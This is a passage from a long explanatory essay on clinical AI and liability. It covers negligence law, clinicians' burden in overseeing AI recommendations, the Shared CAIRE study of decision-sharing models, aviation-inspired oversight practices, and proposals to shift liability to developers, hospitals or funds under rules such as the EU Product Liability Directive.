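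Fear of liability pushes doctors towards whichever choice looks safer in hindsight, often the one with more tests. Whether that means following the AI or overriding it depends on what the AI recommends. If the software classifies a cancerous nodule as harmless, for example, accepting its output delays the diagnosis, so a cautious doctor has a reason to order a biopsy anyway.

Doctors have some reason to worry about liability for overriding an AI system. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist whom a court might criticise for failing to use a system that is good at finding tumours. But Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (*Medical Law Review*), argues that declining to follow a more accurate machine is not automatically negligent. Under the *Bolam* test, responsible doctors must support the decision, and since the 1997 case of *Bolitho* their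 opinion must also have a logical basis. A machine's average accuracy doesn't settle whether a decision meets either requirement, because software that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this doctor on this patient, and it may do well overall while failing patients whom its training data underrepresent.

Berz would expect a clinician to follow a tool's recommendation, or to have good clinical reasons for departing from it, only under three conditions. The use of the tool must be lawful and suitable for the patient. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance on treatments and technologies for the NHS, must have endorsed that use, or it must have become accepted practice. The clinician must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced the recommendation. The endocrinologist would therefore be fairly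 safe in overriding an unendorsed tool that gave no reasons, provided that other specialists would also have taken the nodule for a cyst. If an endorsed tool had pointed to a suspicious feature, they would need to explain why that feature was innocent.

Berz's proposed conditions build on existing case law, but a court might draw the line elsewhere. The reply still considerably weakens the claim that doctors lose whichever way they choose, because they are liable for unreasonable choices, not for reasonable ones that turn out badly. The same reasoning protects a doctor who follows a NICE-endorsed tool within its intended use, unless other evidence contradicts the output or the tool's instructions warn against relying on it for that kind of patient.

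This protection takes work. Clyde & Co recommends that clinicians who consult a chatbot record why they used it, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the patient, and why they agreed with it. Berz adds that courts may draw conclusions against a party that should have kept records of an AI output and did not. The endocrinologist who correctly dismisses a false alert therefore has to justify the decision in writing, and would have to do so for every false alert that day. Toro-Tobon and colleagues are right to count this as a burden of the arrangement, even when nobody sues.

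### Knowing when to trust it

In a 2025 viewpoint for *JAMA Health Forum*, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argue that expecting doctors to catch AI errors demands an unrealistic degree of calibration, because doctors must trust the software when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong. A doctor who becomes more suspicious of the software is less likely to rely on bad advice but more likely to ignore good advice. Myers calls this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), and describes doctors complaining that AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, "and I don't know when or why".

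The three authors use the word "superhuman" for the habit, among the public as well as in hospitals, of crediting doctors with extraordinary mental and moral capacities and then holding them to standards that nobody could meet. In Texas McCombs' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?*, Myers compares doctors to pilots who must design their own aircraft while flying it. The comparison overstates what the law demands, since no court requires doctors to understand AI perfectly, but it is closer to how the public assigns blame. The authors cite research in which people viewed physicians as more liable than hospitals, vendors or regulators when AI contributed to a bad outcome.

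The paper's account of how doctors learn is more convincing than the comparison with pilots. To learn how far to trust a tool, doctors have to find out afterwards whether they were right. An endocrinologist who overrides an alert may never see the patient again, and one who orders a biopsy learns the result for one nodule, not how the tool performs across hundreds. The hospital can collect that information far more easily, so the paper recommends that it track outcomes and tell doctors where the tool succeeds and fails. The paper's prediction that anxiety about relying on AI too much or too little will cause burnout and more mistakes is weaker. Patil explains in Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI* that it extrapolates from general research on people who constantly second-guess themselves, not from studies of doctors using AI.

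### When review becomes a formality

If checking is this hard, busy clinicians may stop doing it seriously. *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet* by Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), argues that having a human in the loop works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". Clinicians glance at the output and approve it, partly because of automation bias and partly because their institutions give them no time to do more. According to the paper, the problem is worst in many low-income and middle-income countries, where one clinician may care for a very large number of patients. A safeguard that needs someone to be always available is unrealistic there and may even add to the risk.

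Abulibdeh and colleagues also raise a problem that more time would not solve. AI can reproduce existing health care inequalities on a very large scale, and some of the harm falls on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. A tool could perform acceptably for women on average and for Black patients on average, but still do badly for Black women. A clinician who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice this pattern, however carefully they examine each recommendation.

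A review that has become a formality may prevent few errors, but it can still make the reviewer liable. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that current rules treat responsibility as an individual matter and so hide the part organisations played. A radiologist who approves two hundred outputs in a shift has signed for each of them, but the record does not show who decided that one person could review so many.

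Hospitals could avoid some of this by giving clinicians better conditions. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen name four requirements for meaningful oversight, which Duke Health's *Comment* summarises. Clinicians must understand the system, have enough time to judge its output, be entitled to disagree with it, and be able to step in. The endocrinologist in the *BMJ* example can disagree and step in, since nobody can force a doctor to order a biopsy. But understanding the system depends on the developer, who knows how the tool performs, and having enough time depends on the hospital, which sets the length of the appointment.

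Clinicians may also have to make up for what regulators leave undone. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that radiology software is regulated as a medical device, but hospitals often develop their own emergency department risk scores without regulation, and the generative AI used in general practice is often an unregulated general-purpose product. According to *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), regulators and hospitals can do part of the work of making medical AI safe, but much of it falls to the individual provider. A GP who consults a general-purpose chatbot may be the only person who checks whether it is suitable for that use.

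Neither the *BMJ* analysis nor the *Lancet* viewpoint set out to measure whether clinicians approve AI outputs without checking them properly. The point about liability holds even if clinicians check fairly well, because a court can still blame them for the errors they miss.

### Who pays, and what clinicians still bear

Clinicians seldom pay damages themselves. In England, the NHS covers its employees, and a state-backed scheme covers GPs for their NHS work. Doctors in private practice buy insurance or belong to an organisation that indemnifies them. Damages for an AI error in an NHS hospital would therefore usually come from public funds, and most NHS clinicians would not "absorb liability" in the sense of paying for the harm.

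This cover isn't quite complete. Clyde & Co warns of "silent AI", meaning insurance policies that don't make clear whether they cover losses from AI-assisted decisions, which could matter a great deal to a doctor in private practice. Even with full cover, the case still centres on the clinician, because vicarious liability depends on the employee's fault. Pulse's *Government urged to change law to reduce GP liability for AI errors* reports a similar concern about GPs, whom patients may sue even though the state would pay. A doctor can therefore be found negligent, and may face questions from an employer or a professional regulator, without losing any money.

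The psychological harm can be worse. Researchers call a clinician traumatised by a medical error a "second victim", after the patient. Lawton and colleagues cite earlier work showing that clinicians often feel responsible for an incident even when the organisation was at fault, and that some develop depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Some have died by suicide. An indemnity does not relieve the distress of a doctor who believes they injured a patient by trusting an AI recommendation.

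Clinicians often cope with an error by learning from it. A nurse who has misprogrammed a morphine pump can change how she checks it, and the ward can buy a pump with a clearer keypad. Lawton and colleagues fear that AI will take away this way of coping, because nobody may be able to explain why the software made its mistake. The doctor would still feel guilty but could draw only the crude lesson to stop using the software.

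The harm to clinicians after ordinary errors is well documented, but the extra harm from AI is a prediction. That extra harm would also depend on the error. The Amsterdam cardiologists whose AI scribe transcribed a stomach drug as "plant care" could learn to read drug names more carefully without knowing why the software made the mistake. A doctor whose patient was harmed by a plausible but wrong dose has much less to learn from, unless someone investigates how the software performed on similar patients.

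### Which errors are beyond a clinician's control

Clinicians already answer for decisions based on tests whose workings they cannot inspect, and Lawton and colleagues largely accept this. They mention software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity, as a familiar tool whose inner workings doctors cannot easily see. They would be happier with AI that worked similarly, offering predictions or pointing out relevant data for the doctor and patient to discuss, and they think clinicians could then accept liability more comfortably. Their argument therefore depends on the clinician having too little else to go on, as well as on the AI's opacity.

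Evidence of reliability can make up for some of this. A doctor may know little about a drug's trials, but knows that the drug had to meet clear standards of safety and effectiveness before anyone could prescribe it. Berz argues that the current approval process for AI devices gives no comparable assurance, and that doctors can rarely tell whether the training data resemble their own patients. Better validation would strengthen the comparison with established tests and weaken the liability sink argument.

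Clinicians could also have caught some of the errors that critics attribute to AI. The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) warns that doctors who follow a bad recommendation could be "held wholly liable". The society defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in moving liability elsewhere. The paper gives two hypothetical cases. In one, a 69-year-old woman on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, tells her GP practice about recent diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI system recommends a higher dose, the GP agrees, and a week later she is in hospital with a serious bleed. In the other, software finds nothing wrong on a chest X-ray, and a radiologist, reassured by this, reports no significant abnormality. The patient turns out to have lung cancer, and a second look at the same X-ray shows an abnormality that should have led to more tests.

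The GP had been told about an illness that can change how warfarin acts, and the radiologist had the abnormality on the screen. Both could have caught the mistake, though the software made that less likely. These cases support sharing liability with the developer, as the Medical Protection Society recommends, but they don't show clinicians being blamed for something they could not have known. The society accepts that the radiologist should bear some of the liability.

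The diabetes system that is less accurate for some ethnic groups is a much better example. Nothing about the individual patient reveals the fault, and the recommendation may look sensible. Only someone who compares the system's results across many patients can find it, which usually means the developer or the hospital. Holding doctors accountable to make them more careful would not help here, because a doctor who took twice as long over the recommendation would still have no reason to reject it.

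## The case for redesigning the tool and the clinician's role

Some critics of relying on clinicians to catch AI errors would keep clinicians responsible but give them a job that a person can do. They think a doctor can fairly be held responsible for a decision made with AI if the software helps with the parts it is good at and the hospital gives the doctor the time and knowledge to judge its output. Most of their proposals concern what appears on the screen, when it appears, and what clinicians learn before using the tool.

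The main study behind this view is Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation), by a team from York and Bradford, several of whom also co-wrote the paper on liability sinks. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) report the results in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*. The off-switch is clinicians' ability to stop using a tool they find burdensome. If they do, patients gain nothing from it either.

### Six ways of sharing a decision

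The team compared six arrangements, or "models", for a consultation. The second is the one they consider most common in healthcare.

| Model | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Traditional | Nothing | Talks to the patient and decides with them |
| 2. Prevalent | Recommends a treatment, using the electronic record | Talks to the patient, then accepts or replaces the recommendation |
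| 3. No recommendation | Highlights useful information, including risk figures | Talks to the patient and decides with them |
| 4. Recommendation with information | Provides both | Talks to the patient and decides with them |
| 5. Conversational, for efficiency | Talks to the patient and agrees a decision | Signs it off, or rejects it and arranges a consultation |
| 6. Conversational, for quality | Talks to the patient, then passes on the conversation with a recommendation | Talks to the patient again before deciding |

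The researchers wrote six cases. Three were about whether a patient with diabetes should start insulin, and three were about whether to advise a pregnant woman to have a caesarean section. In the first case of each kind, the AI's advice agreed with clinical guidance. In the second, it went against the guidance. The AI recommended insulin for a pregnant patient with diabetes when guidance recommended something else. It recommended a vaginal birth for the obstetric patient even though she had a vertical scar from an earlier caesarean at 26 weeks, a well-established reason to avoid vaginal birth. In the third case of each kind, the right course was unclear, but the AI oversimplified the problem and offered only one of the possible treatments.

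The researchers simulated the AI by writing its outputs in advance and displaying them in a mock patient record, a technique known as "Wizard of Oz" prototyping. Twenty-one NHS clinicians, from specialty trainees to consultants, each held three consultations with actors playing patients, using a different model each time. The researchers interviewed the clinicians and surveyed the actors. They also asked outside clinicians to read transcripts and judge the decisions, as a rough imitation of the *Bolam* test.

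### What they found

The clinicians generally preferred Model 3, which gave them information without a recommendation. Several found a bare recommendation too black and white for the patient in front of them. One obstetric doctor pointed out that the AI had ignored a woman's trauma from her last delivery. Others wanted to know how the software had reached its answer, but finding out would have taken time they hoped to save. The clinicians liked having exact figures for risks they remembered only roughly, and some showed these figures to the patient. However, some disliked searching through the AI's conversation with the patient in Model 6 for the few useful lines.

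Model 5 should have saved the most time, because the clinician could approve the AI's agreement with the patient without a consultation, but every clinician given this model chose to see the patient anyway.

All 21 clinicians expected to be liable if the patient came to harm. One allowed an exception for an AI that read the notes, made the decision and dealt with the patient without any clinician taking part.

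The patient actors mostly agreed. When asked who would be responsible for harm, they named the clinician after 91% of consultations that used the bare recommendation and 60% of those that used information alone. They could name more than one party, and they named the AI much less often. Each percentage comes from only ten or eleven consultations, so the difference between the two models could easily be chance, although it looks encouraging for Model 3.

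The clinicians were unanimous about their own liability, but fewer than half of the answers from their peers, the outside reviewers, put responsibility on the clinician alone. Lawton and colleagues give the number of reviewers as 27 in one place and 28 in another. Their text says that 45% of the reviewers' answers (30 of 67) placed responsibility on the clinician, while the accompanying chart shows 28%. The 45% is probably correct, because the other shares in the chart add up to 54%. Another 27% of the answers fell outside the listed choices. Some of these named the hospital trust, and others said responsibility would depend on the harm.

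Shared CAIRE provides better evidence of clinicians' preferences than of patient safety. The study treated no patients, and each clinician tried only half of the models. The reviewers agreed with the outcome in 73% of their reviews, but the published results do not compare agreement between models, so they cannot show that Model 3 led to better decisions.

A clinician's discomfort with a recommendation is also a poor sign that the recommendation was wrong. One diabetes doctor felt pressure to start a patient on insulin and would otherwise have continued with lifestyle changes. Lawton and colleagues cite this as a case of "algorithmic deference", where a clinician follows the software against their own judgement. But the patient was the lorry driver in the first diabetes case, where the AI's advice matched clinical guidance, so the pressure may have led the doctor to the better decision.

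The MPS Foundation, the research foundation of the Medical Protection Society, funded the study. This gives little reason to doubt what the clinicians said in their interviews. The funding matters more for the recommendation that health services hold back AI recommender systems until product liability law changes, since that would suit an organisation that pays for doctors' defence.

### The insulin decision under two tools

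The case of the pregnant woman with diabetes shows how a recommending tool changes the doctor's job. If the tool recommends starting insulin and the doctor disagrees, the doctor has to work out both what is right for the patient and why the tool recommended insulin. The doctor may not be able to work out why if the tool gives no reasons. One doctor who saw this case with a recommendation felt uncomfortable and suspected that they were missing something. Another, using Model 6, thought the patient might arrive believing that the decision had already been made, leaving the doctor to talk her out of it. A doctor who rejects the recommendation may also have to justify the override later.

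An informing tool might show the patient's recent blood sugar readings and the risks of starting insulin. The doctor compares these with the guidance, asks the patient what she wants and then decides. The doctor has no advice to override, and uses the time to focus on the patient instead of disagreeing with the software. One doctor who saw the same case under Model 3 showed the patient the screen to explain the risks of insulin.

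A tool that informs rather than recommends can still be wrong, and its mistakes may be harder to notice. When a recommendation clashes with the doctor's judgement, the doctor at least has reason to suspect an error. But if a risk figure is somewhat too low for patients of a particular ethnic background, the doctor may base a careful decision on it without noticing the problem. Removing the recommendation therefore does little about the hidden faults that make the liability sink argument most persuasive. Lawton and colleagues partly accept this, since they also want companies to tell clinicians what the tool is for, where it was validated, what its training data leave out and which thresholds it uses.

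Recommendations could also be easier to work with than Model 2 makes them. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes clinicians thinking aloud as they used an AI that recommended treatments. Some ignored it throughout, some accepted part of every recommendation, some accepted or rejected each one as a whole, and some weighed and adjusted the parts of each one. A doctor in the last group might agree that a patient needs insulin but start with a lower dose. A tool that listed the drug, dose and timing separately would make this easier than one that gave a single answer.

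### Putting the doctor's judgement first

Another approach keeps the recommendation but delays it. In *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, Kostick-Quenet and Gerke call for interface features that nudge clinicians to think more critically about AI. In one such design, the doctor enters a provisional decision, such as "no insulin yet", before the software reveals its recommendation, and then keeps or changes that decision. The AI can't influence the first decision, and the record shows what the doctor thought without it.

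Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested something close to this in emergency care. They gave 35 clinicians from six American health systems 12 simulated cases of badly injured children and had them decide, against a countdown clock, whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Some cases had no AI. In others, a simulated AI display collected the important findings as a voice reported them. In a third group, the display also gave risk predictions and recommendations, but only after the voice report ended, when most clinicians had already answered. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

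The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations together as with no AI. Information alone made no significant difference. The two kinds of AI display didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't prove that recommendations are better than information, but it is some evidence against a general rule of leaving recommendations out. The clinicians also liked the combined display best, whereas those in Shared CAIRE generally preferred information alone.

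It is less clear whether the recommendations themselves caused the improvement. Of the 306 decisions for which the AI had a correct recommendation, only 15 involved a clinician switching from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing it. Final answers given before the recommendation appeared were also more accurate in the recommendation group (64%) than in the information-only group (55%), although both groups had seen the same kind of display up to then. Chance or differences between the cases may explain part of the result. Still, one emergency doctor said that even a wrong recommendation was useful if it made the doctor stop and think, a benefit that such a design should have.

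Asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI's recommendation has drawbacks. Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this made people less likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and users found such systems less useful. People short of time may also anchor on their own first answer instead of the AI's. The design probably suits an outpatient clinic better than a resuscitation room, where a doctor may not have time to answer the same question twice.

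### When a number works like a recommendation

A risk score can push a doctor towards a treatment without naming it. Suppose the protocol is to start insulin above a certain risk, and the software reports a figure just over that level. A doctor who decides against insulin has to explain why, much as if the software had recommended insulin. The score also stays on the record, so a lawyer could ask why the doctor disregarded it. Lawton and colleagues warn hospitals against creating "de facto recommender systems", for example by linking a diagnostic tool directly to a protocol that dictates the treatment.

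The team's own interviews suggest that this can happen without a protocol. One doctor who used Model 3 for the ambiguous diabetes case found the output surprising, felt guilty for perhaps not knowing better, and still disagreed with it. Another described acting as a "vessel" for the facts on the screen in two consultations, one of which used Model 3. That is close to the complaint about recommender systems that led the team to propose Model 3. These are two remarks from a small study, but both involve Model 3, which was meant to prevent the problem.

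"Information" can mean data the doctor must interpret, such as past blood sugar readings, or a predicted risk, which is already partly an interpretation. Model 3 included predictions, but Mastrianni and colleagues left them out of their information-only display and showed them with the recommendation instead. Their finding that information alone brought no significant benefit therefore does not directly test Model 3.

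The case for tools that give information without recommendations is convincing for decisions that depend on what the patient wants, but fairly weak for alarms. For a woman considering a vaginal birth after a caesarean, a tool can show the risk that her womb will tear next to the risks of another operation. Two women with identical figures could reasonably choose differently, because one fears surgery and the other had a traumatic labour, and a tool that makes no recommendation leaves that choice open. A sepsis alert has one obvious response, which is to assess the patient urgently, so calling it "information" does little to reduce its influence on the decision.

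### Four conditions for real oversight

A well-designed screen helps little if the clinician has only thirty seconds to read it. Van de Sande and colleagues set four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge, time, authority and the practical ability to intervene. These conditions cover the clinician's working situation as well as the tool.

Knowledge means understanding the system well enough to recognise when its output is doubtful. For the insulin tool, the doctor needs to know whether its developers tested it on pregnant women. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* suggests that a clinician using an AI agent must also know what it has already done, what it will do next, and when it will stop or ask for help.

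Clinicians need enough time to think about each output as well as read it, and an on-screen explanation can't make up for a lack of time. A radiologist who reviews two hundred outputs in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, even with no breaks or other duties.

Authority means the clinician may reject the output without needing permission or expecting punishment. The person who notices a problem often lacks this authority. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* examined the evidence on discharging newborns from hospital and on AI-drafted notes, and found that staff could recognise, record or report a concern without gaining any control over the final decision. For instance, a nurse might see that the parents are not ready to cope, but the baby is still discharged on the basis of a tidy summary.

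The ability to intervene is different from permission to do so. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (Yu, 2026) describes this ability as the capacity to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of a decision made with AI. A doctor may be allowed to cancel an insulin prescription but learn of it only after the patient has taken the first dose. *The EU AI Act*, a guide to compliance for healthcare facilities, likewise recommends giving overseers the technical means to adapt a system or switch it off.

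The conditions have to hold throughout the life of the tool. Duke Health says that van de Sande and colleagues apply them from procurement through deployment and monitoring until the hospital stops using the tool. That makes sense because a hospital can't easily demand test results from a developer after signing the contract, and an update can make last year's training out of date. A hospital could also check whether the conditions work before patients depend on them. *From model failure to system harm* proposes testing how clinicians respond when the system gives incorrect advice or deliberately withholds a recommendation. Its proposals are untested, and it doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, since that would depend on the use and the setting.

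Even a doctor who meets all four conditions will miss faults that show up only across many patients. For this reason, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into layers. In their example, software checks a CT scan for bleeding in the brain, and the clinician interprets the images with its help. A senior radiologist audits the decisions, while clinical safety officers watch for drift, a gradual change in the software's performance. Developers can then retrain the software to fix a pattern of errors, which individual doctors could not fix by overriding its results. Under this arrangement, the clinician would answer for what was visible in the patient's scan but not for patterns across patients, which would be other people's responsibility.

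W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, goes further. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he thinks current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to use each recommendation safely, and he urges policymakers to reduce clinicians' role in oversight. The layered approach is compatible with this if the hospital funds the extra layers. If it doesn't, the clinician will have a better-designed screen but will still be the only check.

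### Rules borrowed from aviation

Airlines have spent decades working out how people can supervise automation without losing the ability to do the job themselves. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, are mostly eye specialists, joined by three members of Lufthansa's flight safety department. They want clinicians to treat AI as a "digital copilot" while remaining in command, and they propose five practices:

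1. Clinicians should keep practising without AI, as pilots keep flying by hand when conditions are suitable. Hospitals could set a minimum number of unaided cases and measure performance on them. Britain's screening programme for diabetic eye disease already measures the accuracy of the people who grade its images.
2. Trainees should learn basic skills before they get access to AI. The worry is that they may never acquire skills that older doctors merely risk losing.
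3. Medical education should teach how AI works and fails, including its biases and the way a language model generates text.
4. Teams should rehearse failures. European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. Clinicians could practise with an AI that gives bad advice, and hospitals could occasionally switch the AI off without warning to see how staff manage.
5. Clinicians should reduce the level of automation when they no longer understand what it is doing. Pilots do this step by step or disconnect the system altogether. Anaesthetists have a similar option with machines that adjust drug doses automatically, and can switch to manual control if the patient's readings leave the expected range.

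The first and fourth practices address Bainbridge's warning about fading skills. They also go beyond most proposals for "training", which often involve only a single explanation of the software. But aviation's record suggests that expectations should be modest. In 2013, long after the industry had reformed its training, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 set the automatic throttle incorrectly and did not notice that the aircraft was becoming too slow to fly, and it crashed at San Francisco.

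Unaided practice also raises a problem that pilots rarely face. If the AI helps doctors find more cancers, patients whose doctors are practising without it may get worse care. A hospital could avoid this by having doctors practise on old scans with known results, though that would be a less realistic test than a working clinic. Ong and colleagues offer principles and examples, but no trial showing that these practices reduce harm to patients.

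They also acknowledge important differences between the two fields. Patients vary more than aircraft of the same type do, and healthcare has no safety authority as strong or as well funded as aviation's. The most important difference for the fifth practice is that an automatic landing system has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use it, while a language model has no equivalent limit. The model can give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, so the clinician may never get the signal to take back control.

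## The case for moving liability to developers, hospitals or a shared fund

Better software, more time and proper training may prevent some errors, but patients harmed by the remaining errors still usually sue the clinician, whose negligence is easier to prove than a fault in software. Some reformers think liability should instead rest with whoever can best prevent the harm, because making anyone else pay does little to prevent the next injury.

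Applied to clinical AI, this principle would make different parties liable for different faults, although its supporters sometimes treat it as simply meaning that developers should pay. Only the developer can retrain a diabetes system that is less accurate for some ethnic groups. The hospital decides that one radiologist will review two hundred outputs in a shift. A GP may be the only person who hears that a patient has been vomiting. The Medical Protection Society says clearer rules would "align responsibility with control", but it defends doctors against claims and would save money if developers bore more of the cost. Some in the industry accept the principle too. MHRA (2026), a summary of responses to a public call for evidence, quotes an industry organisation that wanted responsibility "shared based on who controls what".

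### Who is in a position to find the fault

W. Nicholson Price II, the Michigan law professor who wants clinicians to have a smaller part in oversight, gives an example of a fault they could not have found. According to The Regulatory Review, an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays performed well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. A radiologist looking at one film could not have known this, but another hospital could have found out by running the algorithm on its own old films before using it on patients. Developers could also disclose more. Fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 came with information about the racial make-up of their data.

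Price writes in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that giving physicians the final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice". National bodies such as the FDA test and monitor medical AI centrally, and hospitals are supposed to test it locally. Price points out that many small or poorly funded hospitals lack the staff to do so, which leaves the work to whoever is treating the patient. In the short term, he would give clinicians a clear and limited role, with the hospital providing training and monitoring. In the long term, he would have the FDA and medical organisations evaluate software with minimal oversight by clinicians, and have experts audit random samples once it is in use.

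Price's proposal concerns governance, but it would also affect damages. If a regulator approves software on the assumption that a doctor will correct its mistakes, the developer can later blame a doctor who fails to do so. That excuse is much weaker if the software had to pass its tests without a doctor correcting it. His point about small hospitals also shows a limit to moving liability onto institutions. A rural hospital that cannot afford to test an algorithm probably cannot afford to pay for the algorithm's failures either without outside funding.

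### Six ways to move the cost

The main proposals differ in who pays, what the patient has to prove and whom they encourage to take more care.

| Proposal | Who pays | What the patient must prove | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | The developer or another supplier | A defect, an injury and a causal link, but no carelessness | Developers test and update more carefully |
| Hospital or common enterprise liability | The hospital, or the hospital, developer and clinician jointly | That care involving the AI fell short and caused the injury, but not whose fault it was | Hospitals choose tools and set workloads more carefully |
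| Vendor indemnity | The hospital or its insurer, which the vendor then repays | The same as now | Vendors take care, up to the limit of the promise |
| Pooled insurance | One insurer, funded by clinicians and developers | That one of them was liable, but not which | Insurers charge more for tools with a poor record |
| No-fault compensation | A fund, financed by taxes or a levy | That treatment caused an injury the scheme covers | Weak, unless the levy rises with injuries |
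| Protection for reasonable reliance | Nobody, unless the patient has another claim | Something worse than following an approved tool | Clinicians follow approved tools, and hospitals buy them |

Strict product liability is the proposal closest to existing law and the one legislators have taken furthest. A developer chooses the training data, sees results from many hospitals and can spread the cost of injuries across all its customers. The difficulty is deciding when software is defective.

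The hospital liability that reformers propose would go beyond vicarious liability. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that vicarious liability covers an employee's negligent use of AI but not the failures of the AI itself. The more carefully the doctor acted, the weaker the vicarious claim against the hospital, even if the hospital's software caused the injury. Making the hospital liable for the whole process would remove that problem.

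Common enterprise liability, which lawyers have also suggested for self-driving cars, treats everyone involved as a single undertaking. The patient can recover the full amount from any of them, and they divide the bill among themselves. The patient doesn't have to find out whether a wrong dose came from the training data, last month's update or the hospital's settings. But a careful developer may have to help pay for a careless hospital's mistakes. The patient can also still sue the clinician, unless the rules exclude individual staff.

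Hospitals can ask vendors for an indemnity without waiting for Parliament or Congress to act. But an indemnity is worth only as much as the vendor's assets or insurance, and a vendor will normally want to cap it and exclude uses it did not intend. A large hospital can negotiate those terms, but a GP who accepts a chatbot's standard conditions cannot, and those conditions may make the user responsible. An indemnity also does not stop a court from finding the doctor negligent.

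With pooled insurance, the clinician and the developer pay into a single policy, so the patient need not wait years while their lawyers dispute who was at fault. The insurer would also see every claim about a tool and might notice a pattern that no single clinic could. This would encourage care only if premiums reflected the pattern, because a flat rate would charge the maker of a dangerous tool the same as everyone else.

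No-fault compensation pays injured patients without requiring proof that anyone was to blame. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme works this way for injuries caused by medical treatment, and in exchange patients generally cannot sue for compensation. For injuries involving AI, a fund can pay patients who may get nothing under negligence law because the doctor acted reasonably and nobody can prove a defect. But if the fund's administrators don't investigate who was at fault, they may not learn what needs fixing.

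Finally, the law could protect a clinician who follows an approved tool within its intended use and has no particular reason to doubt it. English negligence law probably comes close to this already, at least for a tool that NICE endorses, but a statute would make the protection more certain. By itself, this change would be bad for patients, because it removes one defendant without adding another. The protection would also have to cover a doctor who reasonably overrides the tool. Otherwise, an endocrinologist who gets a false alert about a thyroid cyst would have another reason to order the biopsy.

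### The European Union's new rules

The EU has chosen strict product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Software already on the market by then stays under the old rules, although a substantial modification can make it a new product.

The most important change for clinical AI is that software counts as a product whether it comes inside a scanner or as an online service. Courts assessing whether it is defective can consider how it learns after sale, how updates affect it, how well it resists cyberattacks and how it interacts with its users. According to the Medical Protection Society, a company can also be liable for an unsafe update, or for changes in a system that continues to learn. Under the English statute, by contrast, courts assess the product as it was when the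 producer supplied it. The list of possible defendants is also longer, and includes importers, some online marketplaces and anyone who substantially modifies a product after sale. A hospital that develops software for its own use, such as an emergency department risk score, counts as its manufacturer.

A patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link. The Directive makes this easier in several ways:

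- If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the patient shows them to be likely.

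The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In the case of the diabetes system that recommends insulin too readily for patients from one ethnic background, it might be enough for a patient's lawyer to show that the system did worse for such patients and that this probably explains the recommendation. The lawyer would not have to explain how the model combined several hundred inputs. The performance figures would most likely come from the developer, so disclosure may matter more than the presumptions.

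The presumption for complex cases is also more modest than it sounds. A patient in an English civil case only has to show that something is more likely than not, so one who has shown that a defect is likely has already met most of the burden of proof. The presumption should help more in countries such as Germany, where judges usually require more certainty.

Companies cannot contract out of their liability to an injured patient, so a clause making the clinician responsible for every output would not defeat the patient's claim against the developer. The clause could still affect how the hospital and the developer split the cost afterwards, which gives hospitals good reason to keep negotiating indemnities. A patient can also sue a doctor for negligence in addition to bringing the product claim, and a developer that has paid in full can try to recover part of the money from a doctor or hospital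 that was also at fault.

All of this depends on national legislation, because a directive binds governments. Each member state has until 9 December to write this one into its own law. If a parliament is late, patients generally cannot rely on the Directive against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. In the first few years, two patients with the same injury from the same software may therefore have different prospects in neighbouring countries.

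The same could happen within the United Kingdom. Northern Ireland follows EU product liability law under its post-Brexit arrangements, and the Medical Protection Society expects the Directive to apply there from 9 December even if Westminster passes no legislation. Directives normally need legislation before one private party can use them against another, so a judge in Northern Ireland may have to work out how this one applies. If the society is right, patients there will have a strict liability claim over standalone software that patients in England probably lack.

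### Reform in England and Wales

According to the law firm Freshfields, the Law Commission had raised possible "liability gaps" in the current rules before it began its product liability project. In its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), the Commission then asked whether the definition of a product should include software even when it does not come on a physical medium. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gives ministers broad powers over product safety but does not allocate liability for harm.

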